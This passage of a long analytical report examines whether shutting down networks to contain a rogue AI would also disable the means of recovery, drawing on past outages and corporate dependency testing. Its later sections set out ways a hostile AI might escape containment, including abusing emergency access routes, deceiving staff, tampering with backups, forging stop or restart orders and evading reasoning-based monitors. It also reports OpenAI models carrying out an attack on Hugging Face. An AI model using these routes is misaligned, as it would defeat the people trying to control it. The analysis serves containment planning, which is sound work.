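| 8 October | Engine and battery plants; staff began returning to metal stamping and parts of the Solihull factory |
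| Later that week | Car production planned in Slovakia and on the Range Rover lines in Solihull |
| Mid-November | Normal production levels |

The first row comes from JLR's update of 25 September, the October plans from JLR (2025), and the return to normal production from JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

Payments are worth restoring early because the rest of the restart can depend on them. JLR needed parts from its suppliers to build cars, and some suppliers needed JLR's money to stay in business long enough to make the parts. While the payment system was off, JLR broke this circular dependency by paying outstanding invoices manually. It then set up a scheme to pay suppliers most of the price soon after they received an order, instead of its usual 60 days after the invoice. Suppliers critical to the restart got priority.

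The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would cost the UK £1.9 billion and had affected 5,000 businesses, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The centre did not expect full recovery until January 2026. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) adds that the centre modelled the figure from public data on finances, sales and suppliers, not confirmed company records, and that delays could raise it to £2.1 billion or more.

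It's unclear how much of the £1.9 billion cost came from the precautionary shutdown, because JLR hasn't published how many systems the attackers damaged, how long the shutdown took, or what might have happened without it. If the attackers had already disabled the factories' systems, production would have stopped anyway. If they had reached very little, most of the five weeks were spent checking and restarting systems that still worked. The second possibility is more relevant to AI containment, where a government might shut down many healthy systems to stop one dangerous one.

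### When a government cuts off a country

Governments that shut down the internet usually have time to prepare and equipment that still works. Even so, they may cut off services they meant to keep.

In September 2025, the Taliban authorities in Afghanistan banned fibre-optic internet in several provinces, citing immorality. On 29 September, the whole country lost internet access. Officials had reportedly planned to keep 2G, an older mobile standard used mainly for calls and texts, but mobile calls failed too because they travelled over the same fibre. The shutdown disrupted banks and flights, and United Nations staff had to use radio and a few satellite links. The authorities denied imposing a ban and blamed worn-out cables. Connections returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours.

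Iran spent more than a decade building a national network meant to keep domestic banking, messaging and government services running without the global internet. When the authorities cut international access during protests on 8 January 2026, many of those domestic services also failed at first, as did phone calls and text messages. They returned in stages over the following days, but most people had no international access until late January, and even then it was filtered.

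Iran also exempted chosen organisations and users from its shutdown. It could do this without rebuilding its connection to the outside world because it had left many of its BGP routes in place and blocked the traffic with filters. This approach helps an operator that wants to keep a recovery path open, but it is riskier when the aim is to contain an AI, which could try to get out through any approved connection.

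Neither country's experience is much of a guide to restarting a network that is fully off. A government that blocks traffic can leave the routers, DNS servers and login systems running, and nobody has to check them for intruders before reconnecting them. The HSE and Maersk took so long because they had to bring their systems back up and check them.

### The US procedure for mobile networks

The United States has had a written process for shutting down mobile service in an emergency, Standard Operating Procedure 303, since 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities had cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. They did so without warning the carriers or the public, which caused confusion.

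Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown covering anything from a single tunnel to a metropolitan area. Staff at a federal coordination centre for communications ask a set of questions to confirm that the request is genuine and the shutdown necessary, and then notify the carriers. When the danger has passed, the centre uses a similar process to restore service.

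Most of the details are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to obtain the document, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold much of it if publication might endanger someone's life. The withheld parts include the questions used to confirm a request, because a hoaxer could use them.

The procedure covers restoration and names the body responsible for it, but that body must be able to reach the officials and the carriers. This should be simple when the shutdown covers one tunnel. In a wide shutdown, anyone who relied on a mobile phone would be unreachable, and a carrier that couldn't verify an order to restore service might reasonably keep its network off. The public parts of the procedure don't explain how carriers should handle this loss of contact or the surge of phones reconnecting.

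### Hours to cut, months to restore

| Shutdown | Time to cut | Time to restore | Survived by design | Survived by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish health service | Decision 2 hours 20 minutes after the first report; systems going off by 10:00 | Logins in days; 99% of applications in just over four months | Cloud vaccination system | Encrypted data, because the criminals released the key |
| Maersk | 6 to 8 hours | Logins in 9 days; normal business in 2 weeks; full recovery in 3 months | Control of ships and refrigerated cargo | One login server in Lagos |
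| JLR | Not published | First production after 5 weeks; normal levels after about 11 | Not published | Not published |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | Within a day | About 2 days | Radio and satellite links used by the United Nations | Nothing reported |
| Iran, January 2026 | Within hours | Domestic services in stages; wider access after about 3 weeks | Access for approved users | Some smuggled satellite terminals |

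Afghanistan's quick return suggests that reconnecting intact equipment needn't take long. The companies and the health service had to repair damage and rule out intruders before they could reconnect, and the published figures don't separate the two. An AI emergency could involve both problems, or it could leave the equipment undamaged but untrusted. None of these cases isolates that second situation.

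The shutdowns also gave the operators limited protection, even though they were carried out quickly. The HSE decided to shut down four hours after the encryption began, when the ransomware had already spread widely, and managers later estimated that it had encrypted 80% of the HSE's systems. Maersk lost most of its computers before anyone could have ordered a shutdown. Both then had to recover from the attack and the shutdown at the same time, with staff who couldn't easily call each other.

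A company can deliberately keep a switched-off copy of its login system, which Maersk had only by luck. After the attack, Powell advised investing in offline backups and aiming to restore the login system within 24 hours, since nothing else can be repaired until it works. An organisation would need several copies, made at different times, in case an intruder was already inside when it made the latest one.

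## How can circular dependencies be found and removed beforehand?

The simplest way to look for circular dependencies is to ask engineers what each system needs and draw their answers as a diagram. This method misses many circular dependencies, so several large companies also switch off the services a system normally relies on and check whether the system can still start.

### What diagrams and reviews miss

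A diagram drawn by hand shows only what engineers already know. Software can find some of the missing dependencies by tracing requests between services. But according to *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025), the usual form of tracing works only if each service includes code for it. Older systems and outside suppliers' software may lack this code, in which case they produce no traces. A trace of normal operation can also omit what a service needs only at startup.

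GitHub, a website where programmers store and share source code, keeps its own code there too. If the site went down, engineers couldn't get the code they needed to repair it, so the company maintains a second copy, along with ready-built versions that engineers can go back to. That circular dependency is easy to see. GitHub uses an imaginary outage to explain others that may be less obvious. A database fault stops the site from supplying software downloads. To fix it, engineers must run a deployment script, a short program that applies a corrected configuration, on each affected machine. The script could depend on GitHub in three ways:

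- **Direct.** The script tries to download a tool from GitHub.
- **Hidden.** The tool is already on the machine, but it checks GitHub for updates when it runs. If it gets no answer, it may fail or hang.
- **Transient.** The script calls another internal service, which then tries to download something from GitHub.

A reviewer can find the direct dependency by reading the script. To find the hidden one, they must know how the tool behaves when it can't check for updates, and to find the transient one, they may have to read another team's code. Either of these two can also appear after the review, when somebody updates the tool or the other service. GitHub used to rely on each team to review its own scripts, and many dependencies went unnoticed until an incident.

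### Blocking a script's requests

The obvious test is to cut the database machines off from github.com and run the script. GitHub couldn't do this because the machines keep serving customers during a deployment. It built a tool that restricts only the script:

1. The tool puts the script in its own group of processes, which the operating system can restrict without affecting the rest of the machine.
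2. When the script looks up a domain name, a small program inside the operating system redirects the lookup to a DNS server that GitHub controls.
3. That server compares the name with a list of forbidden domains, and the tool blocks the request if it finds a match.
4. The tool records which command made the request, so the team responsible can fix it.

GitHub filters by domain name because its IP addresses change too often to maintain a list. The tool also records every domain a script contacts. It is now in use after a six-month rollout, so a hidden update check should show up during an ordinary deployment instead of an outage.

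Transient dependencies are harder to catch this way because the tool restricts the script, but the request to GitHub comes from the other service. The tool would prevent that request only if the other service were also on the list of forbidden domains, and the list includes only domains somebody thought to add. GitHub acknowledges that circular dependencies can still cause trouble.

### Starting from almost nothing

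BellJar, Meta's recovery-testing tool, blocks everything except what engineers have listed. A test has four steps:

1. BellJar prepares virtual machines with a working operating system and blocks all their network traffic, even between programs on the same machine.
2. The team that owns the service lists what must already be working, such as DNS or a particular storage cluster. BellJar makes only those things available.
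3. BellJar follows the team's recovery instructions, using the commands an engineer would type in an emergency.
4. It checks whether the service meets the team's definition of healthy, and the test passes or fails.

Teams new to BellJar begin with a list that makes everything available, then shorten it until it contains only what the service can't start without. Many discover dependencies they didn't know about. They can then run the test on each new version before release. Every pass also produces an up-to-date copy of the recovery instructions, so staff don't have to maintain a separate manual.

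Meta has learned from the tests that engineers easily forget DNS is a remote service, because it rarely fails. It has since given fixed addresses to some of the systems that help services find each other, and is changing many of its tools to accept numerical addresses. It also found that code for logging and tracing could stop the tools that start services from working. Its configuration system needed its own emergency route because the system itself depends on configuration settings.

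Passing the test shows only that a service can start if everything on its list is working. Suppose a scheduler's list includes a data store, and the data store's list includes the scheduler. Both pass their tests, but neither can start if both are off. To find the problem, somebody has to combine the lists, start with the systems that can run when everything else is off, and check which others can start after them. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that BellJar alone couldn't find such chains, and had begun to combine the results from different teams.

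Meta already had tools to detect circular dependencies when its scheduler stopped a data store that the scheduler itself needed. Lopreiato and colleagues, who described the incident on 25 June 2026, don't explain why the tools missed this one. Engineers started a recovery container outside the scheduler's control, which worked, but they first had to find out which machines had run the scheduler and get the right version of the program onto them.

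Because Meta releases changes in stages, the fault reached only one data centre. Engineers moved its traffic elsewhere, so most users had only a short outage. The account doesn't give the repair time. Engineers rarely need these recovery tools, so Meta makes its teams practise with them regularly.

### Cutting power to whole regions

Meta groups its data centres into regions. A typical full-size region has five or six buildings that share power and network connections, and can draw up to 150 megawatts. In the winter of 2022, a European grid operator seemed likely to ask Meta to cut one site's demand by half or more at short notice. Meta had disconnected regions from its network before, but had never switched off a working one.

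Meta (2023) describes how it then began to practise planned shutdowns. Staff move traffic away, stop the services, turn off every server and restart the region. In the first version of the test, Twine, the system that starts and stops Meta's services, shut down too early because its own components responded to the shutdown signals it was sending to the rest of the region.

On 3 June 2026, Meta described a harder test, in which it cuts power to an entire region without preparing it first. Meta started with new regions not yet in use and "shadow" regions that copy real ones, then moved to its smallest production regions, and finally to large ones that ran storage, AI and data analysis.

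When a region restarts, millions of services have to start and find each other, and none of them can start without Twine. Meta uses BellJar to look for circular dependencies among Twine's components. It also built a recovery kit that, like a black-start plant on a power grid, can start those components if BellJar's tests miss one.

In this work too, the shutdown signals caused trouble by stopping the systems that were sending them, so some services never received the signal and could not be shut down properly. Meta could have kept a list of services to exempt, but chose the simpler fix of letting Twine's components ignore power-related shutdown signals.

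Meta writes that BellJar and the recovery kit have put the threat of circular dependencies "to rest". Outsiders can't check this, because Meta doesn't say how many tests it ran, which regions it used, how long they took to restart or whether engineers needed the kit. Meta also makes the weaker claim that BellJar helped remove "most, if not all" of the risks. The tests so far have mostly covered storage and databases, and Meta plans to move on to regions that are serving users.

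Before its Oregon data centre lost power in November 2023, Cloudflare had tested switching off the two other centres in the group, separately and together. It had also switched off part of the centre that later failed, but never all of it. Prince explains that two systems for processing logs ran only in that centre, and that services meant to survive its loss depended on them. During the restart, staff needed three hours to rebuild the servers that configure the others, and each of the others then took between ten minutes and two hours.

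Cloudflare ran a successful shutdown test in February 2024. When the same building lost power again in March, customers could change their settings after seven minutes, without staff intervention. Cloudflare says that restarting the building took about 10 hours, compared with roughly 72 in November. That comparison is doubtful because, according to Prince's account, every service was back within 41 hours of the first failure. The test also only partly explains the improvement, since Cloudflare had moved databases and added capacity between the two failures. But it did expose a fault in log delivery, which engineers fixed before the second failure.

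### Removing dependencies at Atlassian

Finding a circular dependency can be much quicker than removing it. Atlassian spent four years on a project that eliminated hundreds of them. The company first asked hundreds of service owners what their services needed to deploy and to run. It later added records of network traffic, which keep its map of dependencies current.

Atlassian then divided its platform into layers. Anything a service can't operate without must be in a layer below its own. If every service followed this rule, no circular dependency could block a recovery, because each requirement would lead to a lower layer and a chain of requirements could never return to its starting point.

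Atlassian's existing platform didn't follow the rule. The network was in layer 4, but the code for rebuilding it was in storage systems in layers 17 and 36. Engineers would have needed those systems to restore the network underneath them.

Atlassian now copies critical code to a basic AWS storage service and builds software from that copy every day. It does the same for packaged software. If the copying stopped, staff would probably notice quickly, whereas a copy kept only for emergencies could be out of date for months. The emergency logging system, however, is a standby, and Atlassian sends it a trickle of test messages to confirm that it works.

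The company also wrote a simpler deployment system for the few services that everything else needs. Micros, its main deployment system, was one of the last services to move to it, in July 2025. By then Atlassian had used the new system to build a separate platform for government customers from scratch, which was a realistic test of the restart order. However, both platforms and the emergency copies depend on AWS. The design therefore lets Atlassian recover if it loses its own systems, but not if it loses AWS.

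Companies can also make smaller improvements automatically. Huawei's cloud business uses software that marks which dependencies are essential, so engineers can restore those first. *Managing Service Dependency for Cloud Reliability* (2022) reports that the software exposed more than ten unnecessary dependencies and cut recovery times by over 60%. Some of that reduction may have come from other changes, since the figure is based on repair records rather than a controlled comparison.

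### What Google's exercises found

People and procedures can create circular dependencies too, and Google looks for these in a company-wide exercise each year. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Kripa Krishnan of Google describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters. The organisers shut down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters campus. Several plans failed:

- Some teams had moved their services to their own workstations, which were on the disconnected campus.
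- Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency alerts, but staff could redirect the alerts only through a system that the "earthquake" had disabled.
- The system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site. However, all the critical approvers were at headquarters, and only they could appoint substitutes.

In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it in the next drill, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

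In another test, staff at a Google data centre had to buy diesel for a long power cut without the people who normally approved purchases. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but nobody at the site knew where it was. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

Google keeps key experts and managers out of the exercises to test what the remaining staff can do. It exempts services it already knows would fail and counts them as failures. This avoids a pointless outage, but nobody finds out how the rest of the company would manage without those services. Even with such precautions, the exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue.

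Smaller tests can be useful too. Google once blocked access to a single test database and found a number of unexpected dependencies on it.

Engineers may also come to rely on a service because it rarely fails. A reader's comment on *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* quotes how Google handles this with Chubby, an internal service that helps programs coordinate. If Chubby has been more reliable than its target in a quarter, Google switches it off on purpose. The outage exposes unreasonable dependencies soon after engineers add them.

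### Four rules and their upkeep

**The systems that must start first should depend on as little as possible.** Engineers add dependencies over time through security checks and updates to shared code, so a company needs to test starting its systems from nothing with every new version. Cloudflare also uses AI systems to check all its code against written engineering rules, and somebody has to review any possible violation. Cloudflare introduced these checks to stop old faults from returning, but they only cover problems that someone has written a rule for. Cloudflare expects circular dependencies to need attention for as long as it launches new software.

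**Operators can use a second carrier and check that its route is separate from the first.** Two connections can share a weak point from the start. The FCC (2012) describes an outage in which location data for emergency calls entered a carrier's network at two separate places, but every path from them passed through a single point of failure. Separate connections can also end up on the same cable later, when a carrier moves a circuit. An American industry group set up ten pairs of physically separate circuits and found that only four pairs were still separate a year later.

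If pairs merged at a steady rate, 40% would still be separate after a year and about 93% (0.4^(1/12)) after a month. With a yearly audit that restored every pair, an average of 65% would be separate at any given time. Audits every three months would raise this to 89%. These figures are rough because the sample is only ten pairs, but they suggest that a yearly check is too infrequent.

Since 2013, US rules have required the companies that run the core of the emergency call system to certify each year what they have done to keep circuits separate, including labelling critical circuits and auditing their routes. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), an order adopted in June, ends the annual filing. After 18 months, companies will file a certification under new rules and update it only if something material changes. This reduces paperwork, but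 a company can report that two circuits have merged only if it keeps checking them.

The backup should also use different equipment. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a regional outage at Google in March 2020, when a fault affected a model of network device used throughout one network. High-priority traffic kept moving because Google had other backbone networks.

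**Offline copies.** Copies of addresses, phone lists, recovery instructions and login records go out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. Atlassian solves this by using its copy every day, but that requires a connection, which an intruder could use to alter or encrypt the copy. A company that wants protection against intruders therefore also needs a disconnected copy, which it can test by rebuilding a system from it on a machine with no network connection.

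**Responders need drills** because staff leave, tools change, and people forget commands they rarely use. Drills can also test how responders will talk to each other. In February 2017, a fault logged millions of Google users out of their accounts. Google's teams had expected to manage the incident over the company's own chat and video services, which were a poor choice when so many people couldn't log in. Walcer and colleagues recommend backup channels that don't depend on the failed service, and testing them beforehand.

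Some specialists doubt that drills can show whether a plan will work. Alexander (2026), in *3 Lies We Tell Ourselves About Disaster Recovery*, argues that important parts of a tested plan will probably still fail in a real emergency, and that the main value of a test is what people learn from it. Alexander's example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, where major recovery equipment was due within 9 to 17 hours under the response plan but took one to two weeks to arrive.

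That is a good reason not to trust a complete recovery plan just because one drill went well. It applies less to narrow questions, such as whether a router accepts its emergency password with the network off. A test can answer those, though the result may no longer hold after somebody changes the router.

### What the tests leave switched on

Every test described here left other networks and suppliers working. When Meta cuts power to a region, its other regions can take over the work. It has also disconnected two regions at once, turning off less important features so that the remaining regions could carry the load. Google's simulated earthquake left the company's other offices online, and Atlassian's recovery plan assumes that AWS is available. None of these companies has described a test that also removed its outside carriers, suppliers and cloud providers.

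Separate tests can miss a circular dependency between companies, just as they can miss one between a scheduler and its data store. A mobile carrier might show that it can restart if it has grid power, while a grid operator shows that it can restart if its crews have mobile phones. Both would pass, but neither could restart if both were down for longer than their batteries lasted.

A regulator could look for circular dependencies between operators without switching anything off. It could ask each operator what it needs from others to restart after a complete shutdown, then combine the answers, as Meta does with its teams' lists. The combined list would be only as reliable as the tests behind each answer. The regulator would also have to keep it secure, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

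## Would drastic AI containment disable the means of recovery?

Stopping a single job or cluster probably would not disable the means of recovery, because the developer would still have the logins, networks and tools needed to restart it. Shutting down many networks at once could make those unavailable. Nobody has tried a shutdown on that scale, so any answer for the largest shutdowns relies heavily on inference.

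### What still works after each cut

The recoverability test starts from R₀, the set of things that work with everything off. Widening a cut can remove items from R₀ but can't add any, so every later round has the same or less to build on. An operator that could restart during a national shutdown could therefore also restart after its own outage, but the reverse doesn't follow. Rogers recovered in 2022 while Bell and TELUS were running, so its recovery is weak evidence that it could restart with all three off.

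| Cut | Starting points that remain | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| One job | Staff logins, the network, the company's other systems | Evidence: OpenAI has stopped jobs and carried on working |
| A cluster | The same, plus any other clusters | Evidence for paused jobs, which OpenAI later resumed; inference for a cluster that is fully off |
| A data centre | Other sites, outside networks, staff who can travel | Evidence: Cloudflare's Oregon site and Meta's power tests; inference if an AI may still be in the building |
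| One operator's network | Other carriers, door keys, passwords stored on the equipment | Evidence: Facebook, Rogers and Optus all recovered |
| A country's networks | Keys, stored passwords, offline copies, radio, some satellite links | Some evidence from Afghanistan and Iran, where equipment could stay on; inference for networks that are fully off |
| The global internet | Whatever is at each site, or within reach by road or radio | Inference only |

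The table assumes that the power stays on, except in the data centre row. Spain and Portugal restored their grids within a day in 2025, but they had help from neighbours.

### The case that recovery would fail

Operators that failed while others kept running could rely on other companies' networks. Rogers sent out rivals' SIM cards, and Maersk's clean software travelled over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte. A national shutdown would take down rival carriers too, and a global one would also cut off help from abroad.

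Some operators may also depend on each other. Suppose carrier A reaches its consoles through carrier B's mobile network, B through C's, and C through A's. If A and B both fail, engineers can restore B through C and then A through B. A drill that switched off any two carriers would therefore pass, but if all three are off, engineers can't reach any of the consoles through these networks.

Even then, technicians could drive to the routers, so recovery would only be slow unless the visit depended on the failed network too.

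Time is a more serious problem, because after a containment cut, engineers may have to wait until somebody confirms that the AI is gone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that when a single AI system has acted faster than its overseers could follow and caused losses, the operator must halt it, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and change the design before letting it resume.

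A case from June 2026 suggests how long checking can take even when nothing is damaged. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems, describes a US government order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply with the demand to take Fable down. The government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block it, and access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

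Anthropic knew what the fault was, and its own networks never went down. Checking thousands of routers and servers that an AI might have altered would probably take longer.

Starting points can expire while the authorities hold a network off. If the hold lasts five days, a phone mast's four-hour battery and a control centre's 24-hour supply will have run out, and every ten-hour login ticket will have expired. Door keys, paper lists and passwords stored on routers will still work. A starting point therefore belongs in R₀ only if it lasts longer than the hold plus the time crews need to reach it.

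Operators can stretch some of these limits. A generator with 72 hours of fuel lasts 36 days if staff run it for two hours a day, and a battery keeps most of its charge if someone disconnects it at the start. The plan for a shutdown could include instructions to do this at the sites where recovery will begin. Somebody would have to be there to switch the equipment back on, which is much easier to arrange while the phones still work.

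### The case that it would not

The outages and corporate shutdowns described in earlier sections were fully or almost fully reversed. These recoveries are reassuring, but they don't establish whether recovery would be possible after drastic AI containment, because most of the outside world kept working in each case. Ireland's health service and Maersk also recovered partly through luck.

Some of the evidence from past outages does apply to larger shutdowns. Routers and servers usually survive being switched off, and a person at the console can give them commands. Engineers can also break many circular software dependencies by building one component from scratch, as Meta did with its temporary scheduler. They can't recreate an encryption key or a customer database if the only copy is out of reach. For most networks, then, a very wide shutdown seems more likely to delay recovery by weeks or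 months than to prevent it.

A delay of that length could still be disastrous. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days, even in one region, could cause severe supply shocks, because supply chains depend on it so heavily. Even if a network can be restored after two months, people could run out of medicine in the second week.

Another reply is that authorities can choose a narrow halt, which leaves the repair tools running. This is convincing as long as a narrow halt works. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, meaning a model that a program has connected to tools so that it can act:

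| Place | What may continue after a halt there |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools | Retries, or attempts through another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | Equipment already in use, because export controls cover only buying it |
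| The power supply | Effects the agent has already had on other systems |

Different companies usually control these places, so a halt that is too narrow may fail and lead to a wider one. Cutting the power may also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to work out what the AI did, which would lengthen the hold.

A planned cut can also exempt whatever is needed for recovery, much as OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in August 2026. But an operator can keep part of a system running only if it can separate that part from the rest, which neither Ireland's health service nor Anthropic could do. The order to Anthropic also covered the company's own foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best placed to fix the fault.

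Overall, the case that recovery would fail is stronger than the case against it only for national and global cuts. Preparation could make these larger cuts easier to recover from. A country whose operators had all tested a restart without outside carriers would be at much less risk from a national cut than one whose operators rely on each other.

### Quick for staff, closed to the AI

During containment, unlike in an accidental outage, a hostile AI might try to use the repair tools. A route that lets engineers regain access easily could therefore also let the AI escape. The comparison below is inferred from how each route works.

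| Way back in | How soon staff could use it | How an AI might use it |
|---|---|---|
| A connection left open as an exception | At once | Send its own traffic through it |
| A console on another carrier's network | Within minutes | Steal the password |
| A door key and a password in a safe | After a journey | Deceive somebody who can open the safe |
| An offline copy of the login system | In hours or days | Tamper with the system before the copy is made |

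The slower routes tend to be safer because they require a person to do something at a particular place. The console on another carrier is better than the key for an ordinary outage, but the key may be better for an incident with a hostile AI, so an operator would need both.

Gruetzemacher wants a failed circuit breaker to leave systems disconnected so that an AI can't escape by sabotaging it. But a breaker that fails for an ordinary reason, such as a software bug, will also cut off the engineers, who need a way to repair it that doesn't pass through it. OpenAI's Control Room also leaves systems disconnected if it fails, but OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep running when other systems fail, which should make such lockouts rarer.

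Lifting the containment before the threat is gone would bring the danger back and might leave responders worse off than before the shutdown. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that survived in hiding would return with knowledge gained from its failed attempt. It might know which networks the authorities cut first or which emergency accounts staff used.

Gruetzemacher's two-person identity check for restarting power systems makes deception harder, since an AI would have to persuade two people to turn up instead of one. The number of staff it requires depends on where the rule applies. Spain had eight black-start islands running on the afternoon of its 2025 blackout. Posting two people at one starting plant in each would have taken 16 people, which is manageable, but posting two at every substation would have taken crews away from the restoration.

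Restart orders need the same care as restart switches. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks it to stop "can be commandeered as easily as halted", and wants the checks on such orders to work independently of the AI. An AI could also forge an order to restart. Making a national network easy to stop and hard to restart could guard against that, but an AI could then use a false stop order to disable the people working against it. The same arrangement suits an escalator, where anyone may press the stop button, because stopping it is usually harmless.

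The conflict is less severe if engineers restore the network before the specialised processors that a large AI model needs. The engineers need routers, DNS, login servers and phones, so the authorities could let the networks return while those processors stay off. Gruetzemacher allows for recovery to begin while an AI is contained but not yet removed, though it would be harder. Keeping the processors off is less effective if the AI has copied itself to ordinary people's devices, since these come back along with the network.

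Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. These would keep AI hardware off by default after a network shutdown. They would also add a dependency, because even a long outage unrelated to AI would let the authorisations lapse and switch the processors off. None of them could then run until the renewal service was restored.

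Vermeer's analysis of electromagnetic pulses sets a condition that also makes sense for network cuts. The cut must hurt the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than it hurts people's ability to respond. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might restore itself from backups. If it could do so in a day while operators needed a month, the cut would have helped the AI.

### Repair that depends on AI

Engineers already use AI to diagnose and fix faults, and a broad halt would stop these tools too. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing software fails. One evening, about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a setting that morning. Previously, the engineer on call would have put all other work aside for an hour to investigate.

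Palcuie is one of the Anthropic engineers who keep Claude, the company's AI model, running, and who must repair it without its help when it goes down. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, he says that early that year he began consulting Claude before looking at his monitoring dashboards. He had been impressed by its work on 31 December 2025, when one version of Claude was returning errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, searched the logs and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 new ones, and Claude concluded that the requests were fraudulent. Palcuie says he would have passed the errors on as an ordinary bug.

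Claude is less reliable at working out causes. When Anthropic's servers lose a cache of partly processed requests, they have to redo the work, and the number of requests roughly doubles as errors appear. Claude keeps mistaking this for a shortage of capacity and recommending more servers, although Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He says AI can't yet replace the people on call, who still carry out the repairs.

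By that account, AI was a soft dependency at Anthropic in early 2026, meaning that losing it would slow a repair but not prevent it. That may not last. Palcuie worries that if AI handles the routine incidents, experienced engineers will lose their skills and new ones will never acquire them. Gruetzemacher treats the extreme case, in which people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it, as a form of loss of control in itself.

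AI tools can also fail together. According to Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, an outage at Anthropic on 2 June 2026 affected both Claude Code and the interface that connects other companies' software to Claude. A company that had built its product on Claude and relied on Claude Code to maintain it would have lost the product and the repair tool at once. The outage was an accident, but an order to halt a developer's models would have the same effect on its customers.

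The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest warning against halting all AI at once. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, and according to a statement Perez quotes, Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped them. Constellation Research's news report *OpenAI* links to a story about Hugging Face using GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence. An order to stop every advanced model that day would also have stopped the defenders' agents, while an order covering only OpenAI's models would not have.

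Checking whether a model is safe to restart can depend on AI too. OpenAI uses one model to monitor others, and has used its strongest models to look for ways past its containment. If the authorities banned every model until someone had verified it, and verification required a model, no model could be restarted. The monitoring also has limits. Fortune reports that OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which research has shown doesn't always accurately describe what the model is doing.

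A company can break this loop by keeping a repair model that runs on its own hardware without the internet, along with a record showing that nobody has changed the model since before the incident. A model from a different developer would be less likely to share a fault with the one under suspicion. Responders would still have to decide whether to trust it, and a government might include it in the halt anyway.

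Practising without AI is the more dependable protection. Google keeps key experts out of its disaster exercises to see how everyone else copes, and a company could exclude its AI tools in the same way. The exercise would show whether the tools are only a convenience or whether staff can't restart the network from printed instructions without them.

Such a dependency also makes the AI harder to switch off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that companies must not deploy AI in ways that prevent an emergency shutdown, and that an AI must stop taking safety-relevant actions if such a dependency appears. If an operator cannot shut an AI down and harm has followed, the fallback is to isolate it from the network, cut off its infrastructure or cancel its credentials. Cancelling credentials could also lock out staff who share accounts with the AI.

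### How reversibility affects the decision

Leaders will be slower to order a cut if they don't know how to undo it. In a simple model, let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the damage that a cut would prevent, k the cost of the cut per day, and T the number of days until service returns. The cut is worthwhile if pB is greater than kT, so the lowest probability that justifies it is kT/B, which rises in proportion to T.

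Suppose B is 100 and k is 2, in arbitrary units. If the network can return in two days, a 4% chance that the threat is real is enough to justify the cut. If it needs 14 days, the chance must be 28%. The harm from a false alarm rises in the same proportion, from 4 to 28. The real gap would probably be wider, because the second week without networks is likely to do more harm than the first.

The model also assumes that the cut will stop the AI. If the chance of that is only 50%, both thresholds double, to 8% and 56%. This matters for the largest cuts, because Vermeer thinks a global internet shutdown is unlikely to be fully effective.

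Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the spread of an AI can be as hard to reverse as a shutdown. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped control but still runs on computers that people can identify. A small network cut might contain it then. Officials who hesitate because they fear they can't reverse a cut may miss that window, and later have to choose between a much larger cut and none.

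OpenAI has a rule of pausing research when staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It can tolerate mistaken pauses because they mostly just delay its research. The same rule would shut down a national network whenever staff needed more than 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure because a false alarm would do so much damage.

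Gruetzemacher therefore argues for making society better able to withstand a shutdown, so that leaders will be more willing to order one when necessary. That willingness might also discourage an AI from trying to seize control. One objection is that leaders who find shutdowns easy will order more of them by mistake. If a government's threshold for acting were a 4% probability that a threat is real, it would order a shutdown at 5%, and 19 out of 20 shutdowns ordered at that probability would be unnecessary.

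That could still be the right policy if each cut lasted two days. But if the network took 14 days to return, the loss would be 28 for an expected benefit of 5, which is why an untested recovery plan is dangerous.

Dangerous systems can keep running because people lack a way to stop them, as well as because they are reluctant to do so. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80%. Among AI agents that someone could in principle have stopped, what was missing was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Better recovery plans wouldn't have helped in those 30 cases, because nobody had a working way to stop the agent. Most recorded incidents are far smaller than a loss of control, so they are weak evidence of how a government would behave in one.

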